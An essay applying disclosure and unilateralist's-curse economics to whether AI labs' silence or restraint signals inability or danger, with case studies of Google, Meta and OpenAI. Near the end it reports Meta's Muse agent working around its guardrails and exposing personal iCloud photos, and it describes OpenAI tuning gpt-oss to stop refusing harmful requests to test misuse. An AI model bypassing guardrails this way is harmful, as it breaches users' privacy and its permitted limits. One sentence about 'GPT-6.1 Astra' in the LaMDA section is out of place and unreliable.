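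### Why silence can look like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom also studied audiences that assume the worst of anyone who says nothing, in separate papers published in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a market in which buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Suppose an independent tester has rated every lab's model from 1 to 5, with each rating equally common. A lab can publish its rating at no cost but cannot fake it, and every lab wants customers to think well of its model. If customers assume that a silent lab has an average rating of 3, labs with a 4 or a 5 will publish. The remaining ratings of 1, 2 and 3 average 2, so labs with a 3 will publish as well. The remaining ratings of 1 and 2 average 1.5, so labs with a 2 will also publish. Only labs with a 1 have no reason to publish, so customers who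 follow this reasoning will assume that every silent lab has a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

*Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists some of the reasons unravelling can fail. Disclosure may be costly, or senders may differ in which way they want to sway the audience. The reason most relevant to AI labs is that the audience may be unable to tell whether the sender has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985, and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon, 1988) developed it further. They studied company managers who may or may not have received news about their firm's value. A manager with bad news can stay silent and hope investors will assume he has received no news.

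Let *p* be the chance that a lab has a finished model to show, and let the model's value be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A lab with a finished model shows it if its value is above some threshold *x* and hides it otherwise. Investors can't tell whether a silent lab is hiding a weak model or has no finished model. If they knew it had no finished model, they would value the lab at 0.5, the average, because they would know nothing about how its model will turn out.

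The threshold is the value at which a lab gains nothing by showing its model, because investors value silent labs equally highly. Labs without a model make up 1 − *p* of all labs and have an average value of 1/2. Labs hiding a weak model make up *px* and have an average value of *x*/2. The average value of a silent lab must equal *x*:

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *px*²/2] / (1 − *p* + *px*) = *x*

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives *px*² + 2(1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is:

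*x* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

If half of all labs have a model to show, *x* is 0.41, so labs with models worth less than that hide them. If 90% have one, *x* falls to 0.24. As *p* approaches 1, the threshold approaches 0 and the theory again predicts complete unravelling, because observers no longer believe that a silent lab has nothing to show.

Because all values are equally likely, *x* is also the chance that a lab with a model hides it. We can therefore use *x* in the basic formula instead of an assumed value for *h*, with *p* in place of *a*. The chance that a silent lab has a finished model is then 29% if *p* is 0.5 and 68% if *p* is 0.9. But none of these hidden models is a frontier system, since a lab hides its model only when the model's value is below the threshold.

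Rappoport proved a much more general version of the link between *p* and suspicion. In his model, an audience that expects a sender to have more evidence responds less favourably to every message, so the sender always prefers the audience to think it has less. He mentions research on a "CSI effect", in which jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they noticed what the prosecutor had not presented. A lab with a disappointing model is similarly better off if investors think training may not have finished.

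Jung and Kwon also considered what happens when investors get bad news from another source. A manager who then discloses results that are poor, but better than investors now fear, reveals that he had been withholding them. Something similar could happen if rumours spread that a lab's training run had failed completely, and the lab responded by demonstrating a mediocre model. Observers would learn that the lab had a model during its earlier silence.

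The value of 0.5 for a lab without a model suits investors, who care what the lab will eventually be worth. A rival cares what the lab could release today, so it would assign a value of 0. If the audience judged labs as a rival does, the threshold would also be 0, and a lab that mainly wanted to prove its present ability would show whatever it had, unless it had another reason to stay silent.

### The cautious lab with a strong model

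The standard theory leaves out the lab that has an excellent model but considers it too dangerous to release. The theory assumes that everyone wants to make the best possible impression, so those with the best news always disclose it. If some labs with excellent models stay silent out of caution, silence becomes weaker evidence of inability, so more labs with worse models can stay silent too.

Suppose 90% of labs have a model, and half of the labs whose models are in the top tenth withhold them as too dangerous. These labs make up 4.5% of the total, and their models have an average value of 0.95. Investors who know this will value silent labs somewhat more highly, because a silent lab may now have an outstanding model. Including this group in the calculation raises the threshold for showing a model from 0.24 to 0.32. Labs with models worth 0.3, for example, would previously have shown them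 but now hide them.

About 67% of the silent labs in this example have a weak model, 23% have none, and 10% have one of the best models. Economists call it pooling when different types of actor behave alike, so that their behaviour does not reveal their type. The labs with weak models benefit from the cautious ones, because silence would look worse if no lab stayed silent out of caution. A lagging lab therefore has a reason to let people think it is being careful.

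A cautious lab can try to distinguish itself from less capable labs by proving its ability without a general release. It might publish test results or let an outside organisation confirm them. The theory doesn't cover this, because it treats showing a model and releasing it as the same act. If such proof were easy to provide and convincing, capable labs would provide it, and outsiders would again take silence as a sign of inability. However, a lab may not want to reveal a dangerous capability to thieves or competitors, in which case it will stay silent, like labs that have nothing to show.

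### How people read silence

These models assume that audiences draw the right conclusions from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender has a secret number and decides whether to reveal it to a receiver. The sender cannot lie and earns more when the receiver guesses higher, while the receiver earns more by guessing accurately. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but unravelling was not complete. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

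Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, replicated the version without feedback, working from an earlier draft of that study. They ran the game with 303 participants at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to a sender, who faced two receivers instead of one. A receiver earned 110 points for a correct guess and 90 for a guess that was off by one. If everyone reasoned perfectly, senders would reveal every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender stayed silent.

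In the basic version, senders revealed a 5 in 90% of cases, a 4 in 84%, a 3 in 63%, a 2 in 27% and a 1 in 8%. The numbers they withheld averaged 1.96. Receivers who saw no number guessed 2.26 on average, so they treated silence as bad news but still guessed too high. Without any information from the sender, the best guess would have been 3, and receivers moved about 70% of the way from there to the correct average. Senders also partly caused the failure to unravel. Those who hid a 3 would have done better to reveal it, because receivers who saw no number guessed lower than 3 on average.

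Montero and Sheth also tried two ways to help receivers. One let the two receivers discuss their guesses for up to a minute. The other presented the game as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating, a situation familiar to British students. Guesses after silence averaged 2.23 with discussion and 2.19 with the restaurant story, still clearly above the true averages of 1.96 and 1.82. Receivers guessed lower in later rounds, which suggests that practice helps a little.

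A lab that has released no model may still publish scores from one, and it can choose which scores. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of selection in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. Senders in their experiment could show one or three pieces of evidence. In some versions they had no more than that, so their only choice was whether to hide any. In others they had 10 or 50 pieces and could pick the best. Receivers became more suspicious when senders had more to choose from, but they still guessed too high in every version. Their errors about hidden evidence and selected evidence were similar in size, but selection distorted their guesses more overall because it was much more common.

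Some senders were more honest than the theory predicts. Farina and colleagues call them "deception averse" because they withheld flattering evidence that would have misled the receiver. But they were a minority, so someone who reads three excellent benchmark scores from an unreleased model should ask how many tests the lab ran. The best three of 50 scores are weak evidence of the model's general ability.

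In a more encouraging recent experiment, *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) made buyers unsure how much verifiable information a seller had. The buyers adjusted their scepticism quite well, and if anything became more suspicious. This setting is closer to that of people watching AI labs than the secret-number game, in which receivers always knew that the sender had a number. Koch and colleagues conclude that naivety may be less common when real-world features prompt people to look closely.

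If people thinking about AI nevertheless make the error that Jin and colleagues found, they will tend to overrate silent labs, as the manager did. Repeated feedback would be the natural remedy, but people who watch AI labs get little of it. A player in an experiment can learn the hidden number seconds after guessing, whereas someone who guessed in late 2022 whether OpenAI had a much better model than ChatGPT had to wait until GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If a model is never released, people may never find out whether they guessed right.

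## What rivals' restraint says about danger

The lab with four silent rivals is deciding whether its system is too dangerous to sell. A rival that could have sold a comparable system but chose not to may know something the lab has missed. How much weight the lab should give to the absence of a rival's release depends on how often competent labs misjudge danger and on whether that rival could have sold such a system.

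### How one optimist decides for everyone

In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse, any of *N* actors can take a certain step alone. The step's true value is positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm, but nobody knows that value. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the actor takes the step if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low.

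Suppose the true value of releasing a system is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, in which about two-thirds fall between −1 and 1. A lab wrongly favours release if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If *p* is that chance, then the chance that at least one of *N* labs makes the mistake is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With five labs, the chance that the harmful system reaches the market is 58%, even though each lab judges correctly 84% of the time. The opposite mistake is rare, because all five labs would have to misjudge a beneficial system to keep it off the market. If the system's value is +1, the chance of that is about one in 10,000.

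*N* must count only the labs that have the system, because a lab without it can't release it, however optimistic its staff are. If none of the four rivals is able, the chance that someone releases the harmful system is 16%, which is the chance that the lab itself gets it wrong. With one able rival, it is 29%. If each of the four is independently able with a chance of 0.5, it is 40%.

Bostrom and his co-authors compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Sensible bidders allow for this by asking what the item would be worth if they had won. A lab can reason similarly. Its decision changes little if another lab is going to release anyway, so it should suppose that every other lab that could release has held back, and ask whether release still looks like a good idea.

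A lab should set a much higher standard for release when other labs are also able to release. Suppose that, before any testing, the value of release follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If only one lab is able to release, it should do so whenever its estimate is above zero. According to Bostrom and colleagues, if two labs are able, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four are able, the threshold rises to about 1.

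These thresholds assume that each lab knows how many others could act. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede in a note that real actors are uncertain about this, and that allowing for this uncertainty greatly complicates the calculation. The calculation is still manageable for two labs. If each has only a 0.5 chance of being able to act, the best threshold for a lab that can act falls from 0.54 to about 0.21. If the chance is 0.1, the threshold falls to about 0.03, and the lab can almost ignore its rival.

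### What four silent rivals are worth

The lab in the example can see that its rivals have released nothing, which gives it some evidence about whether the system is harmful. A rival that is able to release the system and acts on its own estimate holds back 84% of the time if the system is harmful (a value of −1) and 16% of the time if it is beneficial (a value of +1). Its restraint is therefore 5.3 times as likely if the system is harmful.

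A rival that is unable to release a system is silent whether the system is harmful or beneficial, so its silence is not evidence for either. A lab that doesn't know whether a rival is able must average over both possibilities. If there is a 0.5 chance that the rival is able, it will be silent 92% of the time if the system is harmful and 58% of the time if it is beneficial, so silence is 1.59 times as likely if the system is harmful.

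If the rivals are independent, their ratios multiply. The last column of the table also includes the lab's own view, assuming that harm and benefit were equally likely at the start and that the lab's tests favour release, which is evidence of 5.3 to 1 for benefit. With no rivals, the lab would put the chance of harm at 16%.

| Chance that each rival is able | One silent rival | Four silent rivals | Chance of harm, with the lab's own favourable view |
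|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 to 1 | 790 to 1 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.59 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 20% |

The manager and his colleague disagreed about danger almost entirely because they disagreed about the rivals' ability. The manager, who counted four opinions against release, reasoned as in the top row. If he was right about the rivals' ability, the lab should shelve its system almost regardless of its own tests. The colleague thought the rivals were behind, which is close to the bottom row, where the lab should trust its own tests.

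The table uses the chance the lab would have given to a rival's having the ability before noticing that nothing had been released. The missing release also lowers that estimate, by the formula given earlier, but using the lowered figure here would count the same evidence twice.

Independence matters at least as much as ability. Suppose the four rivals are either all able or all unable, with a 0.5 chance of each, perhaps because they all depend on a technique that either has or hasn't spread. Their four silences together then favour harm by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 6.4 to 1 if the rivals are independent, because there is at least a 50% chance that all four would be silent even if the system were beneficial. A 90% chance that all four are able raises the ratio only to about 5.5. The ratio comes close to 790 only if the lab is almost certain that its rivals are not all unable.

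Rivals can also make the same mistakes. If all four are able but rely on the same outside tester to judge the danger, they will be right or wrong together, and their four refusals provide only as much evidence as one, 5.3 to 1.

### Ability is not enough

Suppose the lab learns for certain that a rival has a comparable system, but there is a 0.5 chance that the rival would keep it in-house for commercial reasons, whatever it thought of the danger. The rival's silence then favors danger by 1.59 to 1. The ratio is the same for a rival that has a 0.5 chance of being able to build such a system and no commercial reason to hold back, because in both cases there is a 0.5 chance that the rival would have been silent anyway.

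Let *r* be the chance that a rival is able and would release the system unless it judged it harmful. The ratio for its silence is then:

(1 − 0.16*r*) / (1 − 0.84*r*)

A rival with a 0.5 chance of being able to release a system, and a 0.5 chance of holding back for commercial reasons if it is able, has an *r* of 0.25. Its silence favors danger by 1.22 to 1, and the silence of four such rivals favors it by about 2.2 to 1. For judging danger, the useful distinction is therefore between risk-based restraint and every other cause of silence, rather than between inability and unwillingness. A rival saving its chips for research belongs in the same group as a rival with no system.

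The figure of 5.3 depends on labs being fairly good judges. If their errors were typically twice as large, the figure for an able rival's restraint would fall to 2.2. The curse would also get worse, with the chance that at least one of five labs releases the harmful system rising from 58% to 84%. Labs' errors are probably this large when they judge small chances of disaster. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data about such risks, so conclusions depend on assumptions and vary widely between actors.

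Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse but thinks that institutions often keep it in check. In his example, a researcher uses software to find a promising malaria drug, but the software also flags possible side effects. He thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, since the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such problems. In his view, the curse deserves most attention where society lacks such protection, as with tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would fall into all three categories.

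If he is right, how seriously a lab should take its rivals' silence depends partly on what happens after release. A restricted release is the closest AI labs come to a drug trial, because a lab can withdraw access if the system proves worse than it looked. A lab facing a ratio of 6.4 to 1 could reasonably give the system to a few testers. Publishing the weights on the same evidence would be much harder to defend, because nobody downstream could correct a mistake.

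### When rivals watch one another

The calculation so far assumes that each rival acts only on its own tests, but rivals that know about the curse won't do that. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post that builds on Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 work on jury voting, takes the reasoning further. Suppose every lab reasons that the others must have had bad results, and so stays silent even if its own results are good. Silence then gives no information about anyone's results, so a lab with good results has no reason to defer to it and should release. But if every lab with good results releases, silence is informative again.

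The post resolves the circularity by having labs with good results release only some of the time. Suppose five labs are able to release a system, each knows only whether its own results are good or bad, and each considers a wrongful release and a wrongful refusal equally bad. In the symmetric equilibrium, a lab with good results releases about 46% of the time. A harmful system is then released 32% of the time, compared with 58% if labs with good results always released, but there is an 8% chance that all five withhold a beneficial one.

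Under these conditions, an able rival's silence is much weaker evidence of harm, because the rival is often silent even when its results are good. Each rival's silence favours harm by 1.52 to 1, and the silence of all four by 5.3 to 1, compared with 790 to 1 for all four when rivals simply act on their results. The 5.3 to 1 exactly cancels the evidence from the lab's own good result, so the lab is willing to leave its decision to chance.

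Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical actors all follow the best strategy they can share, none can do better by changing strategy alone. Labs are unlikely to decide launches by drawing lots, but the practical point applies to caution in general. The more a rival has already raised its own standard for release, the less others can infer about any particular system from that rival's restraint.

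Rivals may also copy one another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory of what happens when people decide in turn and see what earlier people did but not why. Suppose two labs have openly refused to release a system. A third has good test results but reasons that one good result can't outweigh two refusals, so it refuses too. It would have refused whatever its tests showed, so a fourth lab learns nothing from its decision. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also refuses, as does every lab after it, which economists call an information cascade.

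If each lab is right 84% of the time, the first two refusals favour harm by about 8.4 to 1. Two independent refusals would favour it by about 28 to 1, but the second lab may have had good results that offset the first refusal, and then chosen to refuse by coin toss. A hundred further refusals leave the figure at 8.4, because each later lab would refuse whatever its own results were. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention research on kidney transplants, where patients turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. A kidney that twenty people have refused may have had only two or three independent assessments.

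The lab with four rivals should therefore ask whether each rival decided before it could see what the others were doing. If one able rival judged the system dangerous and the other three followed its lead, the restraint of all four together favors danger by 5.3 to 1. The first lab in the chain may also have had nothing to release, and if the rest mistook its silence for a refusal, their restraint is no evidence of danger. Cascades rest on so little evidence that a single new piece of public information can break them. One rival's published test results could be more informative than the silence of any number of labs that copied one another.

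### Waiting for someone else to go first

In the basic cascade model, everyone knows that every actor could have acted. Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale dropped that assumption in a 1994 paper on investment. In their model, the economy is in recession and some firms find a risky but promising opportunity. Firms are more likely to find one if conditions have improved, but no firm can see how many others have found one. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, a set of Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper, explains that a firm with an opportunity can invest now or wait to see whether others do. If everyone waits, nobody learns anything and the recession continues.

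An example shows how this can go wrong. Two firms think good and bad conditions are equally likely. Each firm has a 70% chance of finding an opportunity in good conditions and a 30% chance in bad ones. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. A firm that finds an opportunity should believe there is a 70% chance that conditions are good, which gives it an expected profit of 0.1. It would expect a profit of 0.24 if it knew the other firm had also found an opportunity, and a loss of 0.1 if it knew the other firm had not.

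If waiting one period costs a firm a tenth of its profit, then in equilibrium a firm with an opportunity invests at once with a probability of 78% and otherwise waits. If it waits and sees no investment, it concludes that there is a 77% chance the other firm has no opportunity, and gives up. When two firms both have an opportunity and initially expect to profit from it, there is therefore about a 5% chance that they wait for each other and then never invest.

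The same could happen with AI systems. Four able rivals, all with good test results, might each wait for another to release first and show how customers and regulators react. The lab would see that none of the four had released, even though none had reached an unfavourable judgment. In a later paper, which Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise, Chamley found no such bias towards inaction when every firm can invest and has its own evidence about conditions. Hidden differences in ability therefore seem to be an important part of the problem.

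In Chamley and Gale's economy, a firm's inability to invest is itself a sign of bad conditions, because opportunities are rarer then. But a lab's inability to build a system usually depends more on its chips and staff than on whether the system would be dangerous to sell, so the lab in the example should normally leave an unable rival's ratio at 1.

In *Dynamic Equilibrium Bunching*, Wang (2011) studied equilibria in which only some players decide in each period, while the rest wait whatever their private evidence. In one of his illustrations, five of 1,000 players are deciding. If all five invest, that is very good news, and treating the other 995 players' inaction as bad news would give exactly the wrong impression.

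### Who gets a vote

Labs could avoid much of this guesswork by voting. If five capable labs that each judge correctly 84% of the time followed the majority, they would be wrong only 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that the actors capable of taking the step hold such a vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how it would go. But they point out that some actors may be incapable only because they once judged the step to be a bad idea and stopped developing the means. Leaving out actors with this chosen inability seems to tilt the vote towards those who were keen from the start.

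This tilt toward optimism can be severe. Suppose ten labs considered building a harmful system a year ago, and each had an 84% chance of judging it correctly. On average, eight or nine would have decided not to build it, and the one or two that went ahead would have overestimated its value. A vote among able labs today would include only those optimists and might well be unanimous.

The people able to take an action aren't always more optimistic about it than everyone else. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. The other people able to leak them had high security clearances. Most of them would presumably have voted against leaking the papers, since people with clearances are chosen partly for keeping secrets, while many outsiders might have voted in favour. AI labs become able to release a frontier system by spending heavily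 on systems they hope to sell, so counting only the votes of labs that are able to release probably does favour release.

The first argument against counting chosen inability as evidence of danger is that the lab may know too little about the system. Bostrom and colleagues observe in the 2013 version that outsiders may lack the facts they need to judge a step. For example, experts who discover how to make HIV transmissible by air can't ask anyone else whether to publish the discovery without revealing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts could instead imagine what others would think if they knew. A lab that gave up on a system before training it has likewise never seen how the system behaves. If that makes the lab's errors twice as large, its refusal is 2.2-to-1 evidence of danger instead of 5.3-to-1.

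A lab's earlier decision to hold back is evidence against a release only if it also concerned the same danger. When Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run, it judged that its own preparations were incomplete, which is different from judging that nobody should sell such a model. Another lab would be wrong to treat that delay as evidence against its own release.

On balance, when a rival can't release a system because of its own earlier decision, a lab should count that decision as evidence of danger if the rival made it because of dangers that apply to the system in question, and if there is a record from the time. The lab should give the decision less weight than a refusal by a rival that has tested the finished system. It should not count the missing release as additional evidence, because that only follows from the decision.

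Counting a rival's abandoned project can change what the lab ought to do. Suppose one of its four rivals has a comparable system and could sell it at a profit, but is holding it back because of the danger. Another abandoned a similar project a year ago for well-documented safety reasons, and the remaining two are behind. The first rival's refusal to release is 5.3-to-1 evidence of harm, which cancels out the lab's own good results. The lab should then put the chance of harm at 50% if it ignores the abandoned project, or 69% if it counts that decision as 2.2-to-1 evidence of harm.

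## How lag passes for caution, and caution for lag

A lab can treat a rival's restraint as a warning only if it knows why the rival held back. The rival's statements to the press are the simplest source to check, but they are unreliable, because a rival that is merely behind has good reason to give the same explanation as one that examined the danger and decided against release.

### When a lagging lab gains by citing safety

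A lab that is six months behind can admit that its model isn't finished or announce that it is taking extra time over safety. Citing safety costs it no revenue, because it had nothing to sell in those six months anyway. Outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the model. The claim will also appeal to customers and legislators, who value care, and investors may conclude from it that the model is powerful enough to worry about.

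A lab that has fallen behind has less reason to claim it is being cautious if someone might expose the claim as false. Employees know how the training runs went, and some of them talk to reporters. The model may also come out eventually and turn out to be mediocre.

To see how these incentives affect labs that really are cautious, suppose that 100 labs have released nothing comparable, 20 because of the danger and 80 because they are behind. All 20 cautious labs cite safety. Any lab that cites safety earns 100 points of credit multiplied by the probability, in the audience's view, that its claim is true. A lagging lab loses 250 points if its false claim is later exposed. More lagging labs will cite safety as long as the credit exceeds the expected penalty.

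| Chance that a false claim comes to light | Lagging labs that cite safety | Share of safety claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20% |
| 10% | 60 | 25% |
| 20% | 20 | 50% |
| 40% | 0 | 100% |

With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 25 points, so a lagging lab gains by pretending to be cautious until only a quarter of safety claims are true. If there is no chance of exposure, every lab cites safety and the audience learns nothing from the claim.

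Cautious labs lose the most from this. At a 10% chance of exposure, a lab that gave up real sales gets 25 points of credit instead of 100, the same as a lab that gave up nothing. If it was counting on that credit to offset some of its lost revenue, it may release its system instead, and an even smaller share of the remaining claims will be true. Observers could tell the two kinds of lab apart if the cautious ones made a sacrifice that only a lab with a working system could make.

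The audience in this example knows how common pretence is. Real audiences may be more trusting, as many receivers were in the experiments on silence. Cautious labs would then keep more of the credit for their caution, but labs would also gain more by pretending.

### Pretence and self-deception

People at a lagging lab may sincerely believe that they are holding back for safety. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The book examines how people stop wanting what they can't have, without choosing to or noticing. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, and with rationalisation, which changes what people believe about a thing rather than how much they want it.

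After a failed training run, a lab's managers might lose interest in selling the kind of model they failed to build, or they might come to believe that such models are more dangerous than they had thought.

Self-deception is harder to expose than a lie. A lab that lies about its reasons will probably have internal messages about disappointing results that contradict its press statements. If a lab's managers have deceived themselves, their private messages may express the same concern about safety as their public ones, so a leak would seem to confirm the public account.

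The timing of a lab's caution can be more revealing. Elster argued that a preference shaped by a constraint tends to reverse when the constraint is removed, whereas one learned from experience tends to last. Caution that appears when a lab falls behind and disappears once it catches up is therefore suspicious. But the lab may have fixed a real safety problem in the meantime, or a competitor's release may have changed how much the lab's restraint could achieve.

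### Google's LaMDA

In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA. Google did not let the public use the full system. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* reproduces CNBC's account of the answers. Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, said that Google had similar capabilities but that mistakes would do it more harm. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout.

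Google emphasized the public interest more when it spoke to the press. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that the company needed to consider the broader effects on society and was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

Outsiders knew about LaMDA, which Google had offered in limited form through an app called AI Test Kitchen in 2022, but they could not compare the full system with ChatGPT. They did see how fast Google moved once it had a competitor. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that Fortune (2023) described as powered by LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

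A month later, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation showed how long the argument inside Google had lasted. Fox Business' version, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, reports that two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for years to let outsiders use their chatbot. Executives refused several times. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said they rejected even a limited release of an early version because it did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 to found their own company.

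The same investigation found a commercial motive. Current and former employees said that executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Some tools built on LaMDA invented restaurants, and a chatbot that did the same could have damaged both.

Pichai has since attributed the decision mainly to quality. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" but hadn't yet got it to an acceptable level. In an April 2026 interview covered by PPC Land, he said the internal version he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google may have had a higher bar for quality.

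These accounts are fairly consistent. Google could have released its chatbot, LaMDA, but it didn't meet the company's own standard. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-6.1 Astra. So Google was unwilling rather than unable, though nobody outside the company has shown that LaMDA was as good as ChatGPT in late 2022.

It is less clear whether Google was protecting the public or itself. When it announced Bard, it said it wanted to get the chatbot to testers even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. That suggests its standard had changed more than its model. NDTV reported that Pichai told an interviewer he was excited by ChatGPT's launch because he "knew the window had shifted". If he meant that the public would now forgive a flawed chatbot, the shift greatly reduced the risk to Google's reputation. It reduced the potential harm from LaMDA's false or toxic answers much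 less, although a second flawed chatbot probably adds less harm than the first. Google therefore seems to have been cautious more to protect its reputation than to protect the public.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training, and said it already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Nobody outside Meta could check this. There was some reason to doubt it, because Meta had just entered a specially tuned version of a smaller Llama 4 model in a popular chatbot ranking, rather than the version it released to the public.

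The delay that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in May therefore surprised only people who had trusted the preview. In July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that members of Meta's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning it. Meta moved on to another family of models, Muse, without releasing Behemoth.

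Press reports attributed this delay to performance, not safety. But two weeks after the *Times* report, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a memo on "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A year earlier he had argued that open source was the safer path. A critic could doubt the safety explanation, since Meta became more cautious about giving away its best models just after its best model had disappointed. Still, a company that expects much stronger models has good reason to reconsider publishing them, and may also want to sell them. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered most.

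Meta's next delay also leaked quickly. In March 2026 The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests* relayed a *New York Times* report that the new model trailed the best from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing, and that Meta's leaders had discussed licensing Google's Gemini. Reuters' *Meta pushes AI model ‘Avocado’ rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (2026) cites a source who gave a similar account and placed the model between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. A company whose staff talk to reporters this readily would take a considerable risk if it blamed safety for a delay caused by poor results.

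### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI gave several reasons for delaying its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that researchers had done something unexpected and "quite amazing", and that the result would be worth the wait. In July, days before the new release date, he postponed the model indefinitely to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them. Silicon UK quotes Aidan Clark, who led the project, as saying that the team wanted a model "we're proud of along every axis", which would cover quality as well as safety.

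OpenAI also had a competitive reason to wait. Altman had started talking about an open model soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines with its own in January, and OpenAI reportedly wanted to beat other open models. On the day Altman announced the second delay, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a strong open-weight model called Kimi K2. Outsiders had no way at the time to test whether OpenAI was avoiding an unfavourable comparison.

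OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after the second delay. It also published a study of what a malicious user might do with the larger one. Its researchers had trained that model to perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks and to stop refusing harmful requests. Even then, it fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold. Outside experts had reviewed the method.

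This makes Altman's explanation easier to believe than most. OpenAI said it needed time for safety tests and soon published detailed ones. His point about irreversibility also explains why the company kept launching closed products that summer, including an agent in ChatGPT six days after announcing the delay. And 25 days is too short to train a large model from scratch, so OpenAI could probably have released something close to the final model in July.

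It is still unclear whether the tests caused the delay or whether OpenAI ran them while it improved the model for other reasons. More post-training could have made a noticeable difference in 25 days. If OpenAI was waiting until it could beat the Chinese models, it didn't fully succeed, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis initially ranked the larger model behind the best from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A comparison of the July and August versions would help settle the question, but OpenAI has not published one.

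### Meta's Muse

Meta released Muse, an agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel for its user, on 8 September 2026. A week later, just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to focus on safety and security. He added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post in English. Muse is a product built on a model rather than a frontier model itself, but Zuckerberg was asking for the kind of credit that labs seek when they withhold a frontier model.

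Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, had already said publicly that the company first put off the release in April and that the extra work got Muse over "the minimum bar". But Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) also described complaints from employees in launch week. In one test, someone asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and the agent worked around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos.

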